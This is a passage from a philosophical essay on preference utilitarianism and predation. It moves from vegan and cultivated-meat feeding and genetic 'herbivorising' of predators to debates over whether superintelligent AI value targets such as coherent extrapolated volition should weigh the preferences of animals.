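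The studies that Cecchetti and colleagues review give reasons for caution about plant-based food. Cats digest plant protein less well than meat, and those that got most of their protein from soya had less taurine in their blood. Some vegan foods on sale also lacked essential nutrients. However, this evidence is about particular recipes, and manufacturers can add taurine. Some ordinary cat foods also fall short of what cats need. An owner still can't predict from a blood test or a list of ingredients how a cat will do over ten years on a well-supplemented vegan diet. To find out, researchers would have to follow many such cats and compare them with similar cats that eat meat.

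Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells in a nutrient medium, may avoid the nutritional problem. *UK start-up secures approval to supply lab-grown Wagyu to pet food market* (West, 2026) reports that Ivy Farm Technologies, a company in Oxford, can now sell its cultivated Wagyu beef to British pet-food makers. *Lab-grown Wagyu gets tails wagging with regulatory approval for UK pet food* (BusinessGreen, 2026) specifies that the approval is for an ingredient, but cat owners elsewhere can already buy finished products. *Friends & Family Pet Food Launches Cultivated Meat in Hong Kong* (Mridul, 2026) describes treats and broth toppers made with cultivated quail, which Singapore approved in June 2025 and which went on sale in Hong Kong in October 2026.

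Treats and toppers aren't a full diet, so cats still get most of their food elsewhere. Tierwelt's *Kultiviertes Fleisch im Tierfutter* (2026) lists production, animal welfare and pets' long-term health as open questions. Supply is also small. Upside Foods, which makes cultivated chicken for people, says it can produce a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year, according to VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week*.

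If these obstacles can be overcome with money and research, the conflict between a pet cat's hunger and other animals' lives is practical rather than biological. The cat's urge to hunt is another problem, but an owner can reduce it with a toy or stop the killing by keeping the cat indoors, which is more control than anyone has over a lion.

### Feeding wild predators

In *Reprogramming Predators* (2009, updated 2015), published by BLTC, a research organisation he founded, the British philosopher David Pearce proposed feeding cultivated meat to wild carnivores. He put the number of lions in Africa at about 30,000. If each eats 4.35 kilograms a day, as the Kruger estimate assumed, they would need about 48,000 tonnes of meat a year, more than 100 times what Upside Foods says it can make.

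Delivering the meat would be difficult too. Bruers, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Nature without Suffering*, discuss two methods. People could move predators into separate reserves and feed them there, but this would mean building and maintaining enormous fences, which would frustrate animals that want to roam. Alternatively, people could release robots that look and move like prey and dispense cultivated meat when a predator catches them.

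The robots would give a lion both food and a substitute for hunting, as meals and play do for a cat. Lions' responses to the robots would also show whether they want anything that only live prey can provide.

Bruers and colleagues doubt that robots could be a permanent solution, because someone would have to refill and repair them indefinitely. In an economic crisis the feeding might stop, and the lions would have to go back to hunting. Well-fed lions would also raise more cubs, and their former prey would multiply, so managers would probably have to control the fertility of both.

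### Altering the descendants of predators

A more lasting proposal is to change the predators. "Herbivorising" a species means altering its offspring genetically, a little in each generation, until they neither need nor want meat. Bruers and colleagues think this is the best way to end predation, with robots as a stopgap. They consider it less invasive and easier to defend than altering living predators.

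The giant panda belongs to the order Carnivora and has meat-eating ancestors, but it evolved to live on plants. In the opposite direction, scientists have bred voles for predatory behaviour and found that their diet changed too. Neither case shows that people could turn a tiger into a plant-eater within a useful time. The tiger would need different teeth, jaws and guts as well as different tastes, and it would have to make its own taurine or get it from modified plants. Bruers and colleagues acknowledge that research on the idea is in its infancy.

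Critics also object that a lion that doesn't hunt is no longer a true lion. Pearce asks in reply why we should preserve a creature's nature if that nature causes terrible suffering. Male lions that take over a pride kill the cubs of the males they replace, and about a third of all cubs die this way. He thinks few people would defend the same behaviour in human stepfathers on the grounds that it was natural. A preference theorist can reply more simply that an individual lion may want to hunt but presumably has no desire for lions in the next century to hunt.

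#### Which animals would exist

The philosopher Ben Bramble argues in *Painlessly Killing Predators* that killing predators painlessly would be better than turning them into herbivores. His argument depends on how small events affect which animals are born.

Suppose people alter some lions, and one of them hunts an hour later than it would have. A zebra that would have fled at noon keeps grazing and mates at a slightly different time. A different sperm reaches the egg, so a different foal is born. The same thing happens across the herd, and after a while almost none of the zebras alive would have existed if the lions had not been altered.

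Bramble assumes that an action benefits an animal only if it leaves that animal better off than it would otherwise have been. On this assumption, the programme doesn't benefit a foal that would not have existed without it, even though no lion will ever chase the foal. The assumption also helps the case for the programme, because it implies that no future lion is made worse off. A plant-eating lion born a century from now will never enjoy a hunt, but without the programme a different lion would have been born in its place.

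The animals that can gain or lose are mainly those alive when people act. Painlessly killing predators would free living prey from them at once. Herbivorising predators would do little for living prey, because the predators already alive would keep hunting. Bramble also expects herbivorising to harm living predators, who would lose the pleasure of teaching their young to hunt and sharing meals with them. Some might become confused or depressed.

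Bruers and colleagues find this last claim hard to believe. They reply that a lioness would surely suffer more from seeing people kill her cubs than from seeing her cubs eat more plants than usual. This is a good reply if the killing happens in stages, but it doesn't apply to a programme that kills whole families at once. Bruers and colleagues add that if ending predation turned out to be a mistake, people could reverse a genetic change more easily than an extinction.

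A preference utilitarian can also reject Bramble's assumption. If the aim is to have as little thwarting of preferences as possible, it doesn't matter whether the zebra that escapes is the same one that would have been caught. Suppose predation causes 1,000 units of thwarting in each generation of prey. Over 100 generations, killing every predator at once prevents all 100,000 units. If herbivorising cuts predation by a tenth of its original level in each generation, it prevents 100 units in the first, 200 in the second, and all 1,000 from the tenth onwards, for a total of 95,500.

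In the first generation, killing predators prevents ten times as much loss as making them herbivorous. Over the whole period it prevents less than 5 per cent more, and the theorist still has to subtract what the predators lose by being killed. Bramble's ranking therefore depends heavily on ignoring animals whose existence is determined by the policy.

Ignoring them also makes it harder to object to a careless programme that produced plant-eating tigers with constant stomach ache but lives still just worth living. None of these tigers would have existed otherwise, so on Bramble's assumption the programme would have harmed none of them. Someone who adds up satisfied preferences can object that different tigers could have lived without the pain.

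#### Whether painless killing could be right

Bramble argues separately that killing predators might one day be better than doing nothing, if people could be confident of controlling the ecological side effects. He imagines an evil scientist who brainwashes a large group of people into hunting down others. Nobody can cure the hunters, and locking them up causes them intense pain. Bramble thinks we should kill them painlessly to save their many victims, although they aren't to blame, and he sees no important difference between them and predators.

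The story is persuasive largely because no cure exists in it. If the scientist's victims would eat from a robot, or if their children could grow up harmless, far fewer readers would agree to kill them. Substitute food and herbivorising are attempts to find such alternatives for predators, so the story supports killing predators only if both fail.

Bramble also rejects sterilising predators until they die out, because he thinks being unable to reproduce and watching their species disappear would cause them unbearable pain. A lion may well miss having cubs, but it is hard to see how it would notice its species disappearing.

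### Changing the world or changing the preference

The proposals so far either give predators a substitute for prey or produce predators that never want prey. People could also change what a living animal wants. The philosopher Alexandra Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that nothing in preference utilitarianism itself counts against this, because one can satisfy a preference by changing the world to match it or by changing the preference to match the world.

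Sometimes changing the preference seems right. Zinke imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons can't fix, so her parents might encourage an interest in painting. In another case, a couple can afford only one honeymoon and want to spend it together, but one wants the sea and the other the mountains. A friend who got one of them to like the other's choice would do both a favour.

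An extreme version of this method is Zinke's "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied desires and replaces them with the strongest possible desires for whatever is already true. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the user will passionately want it to be even. The machine maximizes preference satisfaction, so a preference utilitarian seems obliged to connect everyone to it, which strikes Zinke as wrong.

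Pearce's essay describes a real device that works on a similar principle. Researchers have put electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains and used them to steer the animals, which seem to obey willingly. Pearce suggests that the same technology could keep predators from attacking. A lion with such an implant might get everything it wanted, because the operator would control its desires.

#### A landlord and a drug

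A smaller example shows the problem more clearly. A tenant's boiler breaks down in winter, and her preference for a warm flat has a strength of 5. For the same money, her landlord can repair the boiler or secretly give her a drug that makes her love the cold with a strength of 10. In this example, the cold won't damage her health. A simple sum of satisfied preferences favours the drug, but almost everyone would say that he should repair the boiler.

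The tenant presumably also wants nobody to tamper with her desires. Zinke finds that this reply doesn't help, because the landlord can remove that desire first, so she won't mind when he changes her feelings about the cold.

The theorist could insist that desires still count after someone has removed them. If the tenant's wish not to be drugged has a strength of 3, the drug thwarts 8 units of earlier preference and satisfies 10, for a net gain of 2, so the repair, with its gain of 5, is better. But a stronger drug that produced a love of cold with a strength of 20 would have a net gain of 12, so the landlord could make drugging the better option again by increasing the dose.

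On Singer's debit view, a larger dose has no advantage, because creating a desire and then satisfying it adds no value. But by itself the view makes the repair and the drug equal. The repair satisfies the tenant's desire and the drug removes it, so either way she has no unsatisfied desire left.

Combining the two ideas gives the right answer. If removed desires still count and newly created ones add nothing, the drug scores −8 however strong it is, and the repair scores 0. But the combination has two drawbacks. It implies, as the debit view does, that an empty world is preferable, and it lowers a contented accountant's score because she wanted to be an astronaut at six.

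Zinke considers a different addition, which she calls the Preference Principle: we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This rules out the drug, because the landlord can repair the boiler, but allows the parents to encourage painting. Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the principle. The natural reason for it is that people should shape their own desires. That reason makes autonomy valuable in itself, but under preference utilitarianism only satisfied preferences are valuable.

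#### Willing prey

Autonomy is less helpful with animals, because they can't consent to a change in their preferences or reflect on it afterwards. Under the Preference Principle, if robots and cultivated meat could satisfy lions, people should try them before altering what any lion wants. If nothing can satisfy both the lion and the gazelle, the principle permits changing an animal's preferences, but it doesn't determine which animal's.

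Pearce suggests engineering prey to lose their fear of predators once predators have become harmless. Bruers and colleagues consider altering prey that predators still attack, so that the animals no longer feel pain or mind being attacked. They see a practical problem, because animals that feel no pain injure themselves without noticing. They also mention a moral problem, because we would find it perverse to alter people so that they no longer minded being slaves.

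Changing a living gazelle so that it no longer wants to escape would override its wish, but this objection doesn't apply to gazelles born without that wish. On one possible future plain, lions are born wanting only grass, and gazelles live out their lives. On another, gazelles are born willing to be eaten, as though a parasite had taken away their fear, and lions eat them young. Every animal on both plains gets what it wants, and nobody has changed any animal's desires after its birth.

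A theorist could still prefer the first plain because gazelles that live longer satisfy more desires, but this assumes that satisfying extra desires is a gain. On the debit view, the two plains are equally good, and only a value that doesn't depend on preferences could make the first better.

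## An AI told to serve every sentient being

Writers on AI took up the conflict between predators and prey because a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might be able to feed every lion in Africa and decide what gazelles will want. Nobody can do either yet. The woman who slept while a fox killed a rabbit in her garden didn't know about the hunt, so she had nothing to decide. A superintelligence might know about every fox and be able to stop any of them, so letting a fox hunt would be a choice in the fox's favour.

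An AI told to serve every sentient being would need a more exact goal than people usually give each other. People can say that everyone's preferences matter and leave the hard cases for later, but an AI acting on that instruction will treat the lion and the gazelle in some definite way, whether or not its designers thought about them. If it aims to satisfy preferences as much as possible, its actions depend on whose preferences the designers include and how much weight they give each one.

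### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would agree it wanted "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. This goal is usually called CEV.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without giving him what he wants. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people, but he actually hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

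The AI would model each person's mind, work out how that person's wishes would change, and act where the resulting wishes agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might block a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, and preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about. Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of people who all want an AI not to kill them but will never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings.

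Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect agreement. Many quarrels depend on factual mistakes that better information would correct. Opposing hatreds also tend to cancel out, as between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, reinforce one another.

Neither reason helps much with a lion and a gazelle. The lion isn't mistaken in thinking that the gazelle is food, and it doesn't hate the gazelle. Leaving things alone where wishes conflict also works less well here. Two people who want different pizzas can each order their own, but if the AI leaves the lion alone, the gazelle may die.

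### Why Yudkowsky included only humans

Yudkowsky avoided this conflict by modelling only the wishes of living people. In 2004 he suggested letting them decide whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees". He also listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the modern practices that people might one day see as crimes.

His later account gives three reasons for not including all mammals from the start:

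- People might be wrong to think that mammals matter morally. If mammals do matter, people who knew more and thought longer would realise it, and the AI would act on that. Including mammals in advance could make a mistake permanent.
- Animals that knew more and thought longer might want very strange things. They might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule as "God-Emperors" over other, suffering animals.
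- Not everyone cares about animals, and settling the question in advance could start a fight over who controls the AI. People who do care can use their share of influence to protect animals.

Yudkowsky points out that the first two reasons would equally justify the AI's builders in modelling only their own wishes. The case for including all people but not animals therefore depends mainly on the third reason, which is about power. Unlike animals, people who feel cheated can withdraw their support from the project or try to stop it.

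But young children and isolated tribes that have never heard of AI can't do so either, and Yudkowsky would include them. He argues that ignoring powerless living people seems unfair and that their relatives might take offence. His other reason, that they will live in the future the AI shapes, also applies to chimpanzees.

#### Protecting animals through human concern

Animals might still do well under CEV if enough people care about them. Yudkowsky expects that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide for everyone, so a small group that strongly opposes hurting them should be able to prevent it.

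Suppose that five people in every hundred oppose a practice that is cruel to animals, each with a strength of 10, and the other 95 want to keep it, each with a strength of 0.1. The opponents win by 50 to 9.5. If the 95 come to want it with a strength of 1 each, they win by 95 to 50. The animals suffer as much as before, but their pain affects the result only through the people who mind it.

The method of combining wishes matters too. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism by Thomas Cederborg of a scheme in which representatives of different wishes bargain with each other. If they fail to agree, the scheme picks one person at random to decide everything. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that it would be 100 times as bad as the others' heaven would be good. For the other 99 per cent, the expected value of failing to agree is

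0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand control of the whole future in return for not creating their hell. Adding up preferences by strength would not give them this power. The risk would be harder to judge if the bargainers included millions of other species whose considered wishes nobody knows.

### Moret's proposal to include every sentient being

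In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret argues that relying on human concern to protect animals is too dangerous. He asks us to imagine a superintelligence that models only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Everyone else might be fine if those people turned out to be kind on reflection, but few of us would accept the risk. Moret thinks the risk to animals is greater, because people feel less close to them and already cause them immense suffering on factory farms.

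Under his alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI would do what all sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. These beings would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, even future digital minds. The AI would model a squirrel that knew more and reasoned better, without having to change the living squirrel. Moret admits that we have no idea what such a squirrel would want.

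Moret is most worried about suffering on a far larger scale than has ever existed on Earth. People might use a superintelligence to spread wildlife to other planets because they love nature, or to run simulations so detailed that the animals in them can feel. Under ordinary CEV, only human concern for these animals could prevent this. Under his version, the animals' own wishes would count as soon as they existed.

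An AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and then serve only them. This would be a larger version of the landlord's trick of creating a love of cold instead of repairing the boiler. Moret instead requires the AI to always act on the wishes of the beings that exist at the time. He expects those beings to reject such a plan because they would know that any new minds would later share control.

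#### Predators' violent preferences

An obvious objection is that the AI would take on the violent preferences of predators. Moret replies that it would also take on the preferences of their victims. He argues that the wish to be free from intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, so a plan that caused suffering on an enormous scale would go against a vast number of very strong preferences. He concludes that including predators' preferences is much less likely to cause such a disaster than excluding their victims' preferences.

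The preferences of predators and prey still can't all be satisfied on this view, but the victims' preferences are predicted to prevail. That prediction is most convincing for the huge disasters Moret has in mind, where victims greatly outnumber anyone who benefits. An ordinary hunt is less one-sided, because a starving lion also wants its suffering to stop, and in a screwworm wound the larvae outnumber the victim.

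Extrapolating the lion's preferences would not by itself resolve its conflict with the gazelle. A lion that understood a gazelle's pain and could think about ethics might decide to give up hunting, but the living lion would still be hungry. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that CEV would in effect replace people with improved versions, and Moret replies that only the models need to change. The preferences in the lion's model could then differ from the lion's own, and the AI would satisfy one set by thwarting the other unless it found the lion something else to eat.

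Moret also doubts that anyone should try his proposal. An AI designed to value digital minds might create huge numbers of them but fail to detect their suffering. A programming error might reverse the goal, so that the AI worked against every sentient being's wishes. People who prefer ordinary CEV might react so strongly against the proposal that animals ended up worse off. He therefore argues that his version would be the better goal if people could implement it successfully, but leaves open whether they should try.

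### Twenty quadrillion ants

Critics of including every animal also object that people would hardly count. Earth has about 20 quadrillion ants and about 8 billion people, or 2.5 million ants for each person. If every ant counted as much as a human, people would have less than a two-millionth of the total weight.

Giving more weight to larger nervous systems seems a natural solution. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and an ant's has roughly 10⁸. In artificial neural networks, performance tends to improve by a similar step each time the number of connections doubles, which might suggest weighting animals by the logarithm of their synapse count. Each person then gets 14 and each ant gets 8. The totals are

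people: 8 × 10⁹ × 14 = 1.12 × 10¹¹

ants: 2 × 10¹⁶ × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹⁷.

The ants still outweigh people by about 1.4 million to one. Changing the base of the logarithm doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies both totals by the same number.

Even if each animal is weighted in direct proportion to its number of synapses, ants together outweigh people, because a person counts as much as a million ants but there are 2.5 million ants for each person. People have the greater total weight if weight depends instead on how much an animal needs to live on, since a person needs roughly ten million times as much as an ant.

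| Basis of the weight | One person | One ant | All ants compared with all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 1 | 1 | Ants lead by 2.5 million to 1 |
| Logarithm of synapses | 14 | 8 | Ants lead by 1.4 million to 1 |
| Number of synapses | 1,000,000 | 1 | Ants lead by 2.5 to 1 |
| Resources needed | 10,000,000 | 1 | People lead by 4 to 1 |

Other methods of comparing species would give different ratios. Using the median welfare range for black soldier flies, for example, would give a ratio of about 30,000 to one in favor of ants.

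#### When the ants' lead would harm people

Even if the ants have a large lead, people may still get something. Suppose a rich society spends a million dollars a year on each person, or 8 quadrillion dollars in all. If it spends one ten-millionth as much on each ant, or ten cents, all the ants together cost 2 quadrillion dollars. With 10 quadrillion dollars, the AI could provide for all the people and all the ants. With less, a maximiser that gave each person and each ant equal weight would provide for the ants first, because each ant is far cheaper to satisfy.

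People would be in much greater danger if the AI could also breed more ants. The food and space that support one person could support ten million ants, so under equal weights the AI would gain by replacing people with ants. It might keep about a hundred people to prevent our extinction. It would then gain even more by replacing the ants with smaller animals.

This second danger depends on counting the satisfaction of new beings as a gain. Singer's debit view doesn't count it as one, so an AI following that view would have no reason to breed ants. But the view also implies that an empty world is at least as good as any other, so it is not a safer goal to give a superintelligence.

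#### Weights based on resources

Weighting animals by the resources they need would remove the incentive to replace one species with another. If a person needs ten million times as much as an ant and counts ten million times as much, the same resources do equal good whether they support people or ants. But body weight or food alone would be too crude a measure of those needs. The designers would have to assign a value to energy, space, quiet and every scarce chemical element, work out the needs of tens of millions of species, and revise the weights whenever supplies changed.

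Even the critics who suggest these weights admit that they are ad hoc. Nobody thinks that eating more makes a whale's preferences matter more than a person's. The weights serve only to produce an acceptable result, and a preference utilitarian who uses them no longer counts equally strong preferences equally.

A fairer-sounding method gives every species the same total weight, divided equally among its members. Each animal in a species of *P* animals then counts for 1/*P*, so a population of 100 people counts for as much as one of 10 billion. The AI would have no reason to prefer the larger population, and if a smaller one left each person better off, it would have a reason to reduce ours.

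A compromise is to make each animal count for 1/*P*ᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1. If *k* is ½, each of 10,000 animals counts for 1/100, for a total of 100. Quadrupling the population to 40,000 only doubles the total to 200, so this weighting still favours growth, but less strongly. The designers would have to choose *k* separately for each species to keep its numbers at a reasonable level.

### Predators, parasites and birth control

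These weights do not resolve the conflict between predators and prey. Most predators are within a few times the size of their prey, so the two would have similar weights, and the prey would strongly prefer not to be eaten. The AI would have to find other food for the predators, and some are difficult to feed, such as the many snakes that accept only food that moves.

The AI would also have to guard the prey, because some predators, including pet cats, keep hunting even when well fed. Predators also include beetle larvae half a centimetre long and copepods, crustaceans about a millimetre long, so the guards would have to be tiny robots in enormous numbers. Removing predators instead would work especially badly at sea, where most animals large enough for us to see eat other animals.

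The AI would usually favour hosts over their internal parasites because the parasites are smaller. It could keep the parasites alive without harming anyone by growing host tissue with no working neurons and maintaining it on machines. The critics suspect that most people would rather let parasites die out. Hardly anyone objects to the campaign led by the former US president Jimmy Carter that has nearly wiped out the Guinea worm. The worm grows to more than half a metre long inside people and comes out painfully through the skin.

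If hunger, disease, predators and parasites were gone, almost every species would multiply until it ran out of food. The AI would therefore have to control births throughout the animal kingdom. For salmon, that would mean allowing each pair only slightly more than two viable eggs.

Genetic engineering could reduce the work, but it would make animals depend on a civilisation that might collapse. One answer is to give predators a gene that suppresses hunting only while they are eating food that contains a particular drug. If the food deliveries stopped, the effect would wear off within days and the animals could hunt again.

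The AI's task would be much smaller if it gave no weight to animals with fewer than some number of synapses. A threshold of 10⁹ would exclude almost all insects but keep mammals, birds and many fish. At 10¹³, few animals would remain besides primates, whales and elephants, with dogs on the borderline. Such a threshold contradicts the idea that every sentient being's wants count, unless the animals below it are not sentient.

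The critics call the task incredibly hard but not clearly physically impossible. They think a society with superintelligence, very small robots and advanced genetic engineering might manage it after many attempts. They conclude that nobody should make it the fixed goal of the first superintelligence, because an early mistake could wipe out humanity. Until the task becomes feasible, they would give animals weight only to the extent that people care about them.

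That conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's, but he appeals mainly to fairness among people who could fight over the AI, while the critics appeal to the danger of getting the weights wrong. Moret could accept the warning about a first attempt and still say that lent weight is inadequate for an animal nobody cares about.

### An AI that cares about sentient life

In the 2025 podcast interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aim to build AI that cares about sentient life. He suggested that this may be easier than building AI that cares only about people, because the AI will be sentient itself. He thinks people empathize with animals because we understand others with the same brain circuits we use to understand ourselves, and that something similar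 could happen in an AI.

The argument has two weak points even if AI does become sentient. An AI's experiences might be so unlike a gazelle's that using itself as a model would mislead it. And Sutskever acknowledged that some people may think human empathy for animals is too small; that empathy hasn't prevented factory farming.

Patel raised the further problem that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. There might be trillions of them, and later quadrillions. One quadrillion AIs would outnumber people by about 125,000 to one. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also wanted some limit on the power of the strongest systems, and warned that if a powerful enough AI pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly, "we might not like the results".

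Caring about both the predator and the prey doesn't settle what the AI should do during a hunt. Sutskever proposed which beings should matter to the AI, but he didn't say how it should compare them.

#### Alternatives to preferences

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that preferences alone are an inadequate target for AI because they change over time and often conflict with people's long-term good. The paper calls for AI that supports "human and ecological flourishing", and includes trade-offs between species among the problems this raises. Where values are fundamentally opposed, it argues, designing an AI means making a moral choice, not just finding the best solution.

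Replacing preferences with flourishing would help with Fred's diamond or an addict's craving, but it would help less with predation. If a lion flourishes by hunting and a gazelle by staying alive, their flourishing conflicts just as their preferences did.

*Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on aligning AI with diverse values, argues that human preferences often lead societies towards dysfunction even when people agree. It proposes that AI should instead aim to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to differing values only within them. An AI could stay within these limits whether it let the lion hunt or stopped it, so a designer who cared about the outcome would need a further rule.

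### A separate world for each being

Another approach is to stop combining preferences. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes that a superintelligence could give each person a simulated world that adjusts to their wishes. Someone could be a king, a villain or the only selfish person in a world of altruists. This comes close to the world William James imagined, in which every being gets what it demands, and it wouldn't require new laws of physics.

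If the AI could do the same for animals, a lion could chase simulated gazelles and a real gazelle could live on a plain without lions. The simulated gazelles would have to feel nothing, or their preferences would still conflict with the lion's. Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants of a simulated world could be like video game characters, with no inner life.

Yampolskiy considers either copying animals' minds into computers or having robots keep their living bodies healthy while they experience the simulation. A lion whose body was kept alive would still need to eat, so the AI would have to supply cultivated meat or some other substitute. A copied lion would need no meat, but people disagree about whether the copy would be the same individual.

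#### Wants about the shared world

A personal universe satisfies a preference only if an imitation is good enough. A lion that wants the experience of hunting gets what it wants, but a lion that wants to kill a particular living gazelle doesn't, even if it can't tell the difference. Yampolskiy suggests that people would probably be happier if they forgot they were in a simulation. Carruthers could accept that, because he counts only whether people believe their desires have come true. But anyone who refuses Nozick's experience machine would probably refuse a personal universe too.

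Many human wants are about the world everyone shares. A person who wants real wolves on Isle Royale won't get them from a simulated island. If two rivals each want to be richer than the other, each could beat an imitation, but they couldn't both beat the real person. A mother may want to live with her actual son, who would rather live elsewhere. Yampolskiy would let people share a world by agreeing on its values, with a "divorce" option if they fell out, but he accepts that a shared world would suit each of them less well than a private one.

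Some people may also want others not to have worlds of their own. Yampolskiy claims that his plan is better for everyone except those who want others to be worse off. The AI would have to thwart these people, who he admits might try to sabotage the system.

Yudkowsky had already considered giving each individual their own wish and rejected it as a starting point. He argued that a collective system could later decide to give everyone a private world, but individuals who started in separate worlds would have no way to change the rules that divided them. He also worried that an AI that followed only a baby's own wishes might never let it grow up, because babies don't yet want to become adults. A young animal raises the same problem, since it may want food and warmth without wanting to develop.

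#### Dividing the computers

All these worlds would share a limited supply of computers and energy, which the AI would have to divide among them. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the energy in our supercluster of galaxies could support trillions of simulated worlds. That is enough to give 8 billion people one each, but even with ten trillion worlds, 2,000 ants would have to share each one. More worlds might fit if ants got far simpler ones than people, but the AI would then have to decide how rich a world each species deserves, which again raises the problem of moral weight.

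Births would exhaust any fixed supply. If a salmon could have real offspring, a single spawning might produce more than a thousand hatchlings, each needing its own world, and those that grew up could spawn in turn. The AI could give her simulated young that feel nothing, but if she wants living offspring, that preference would still be unsatisfied.
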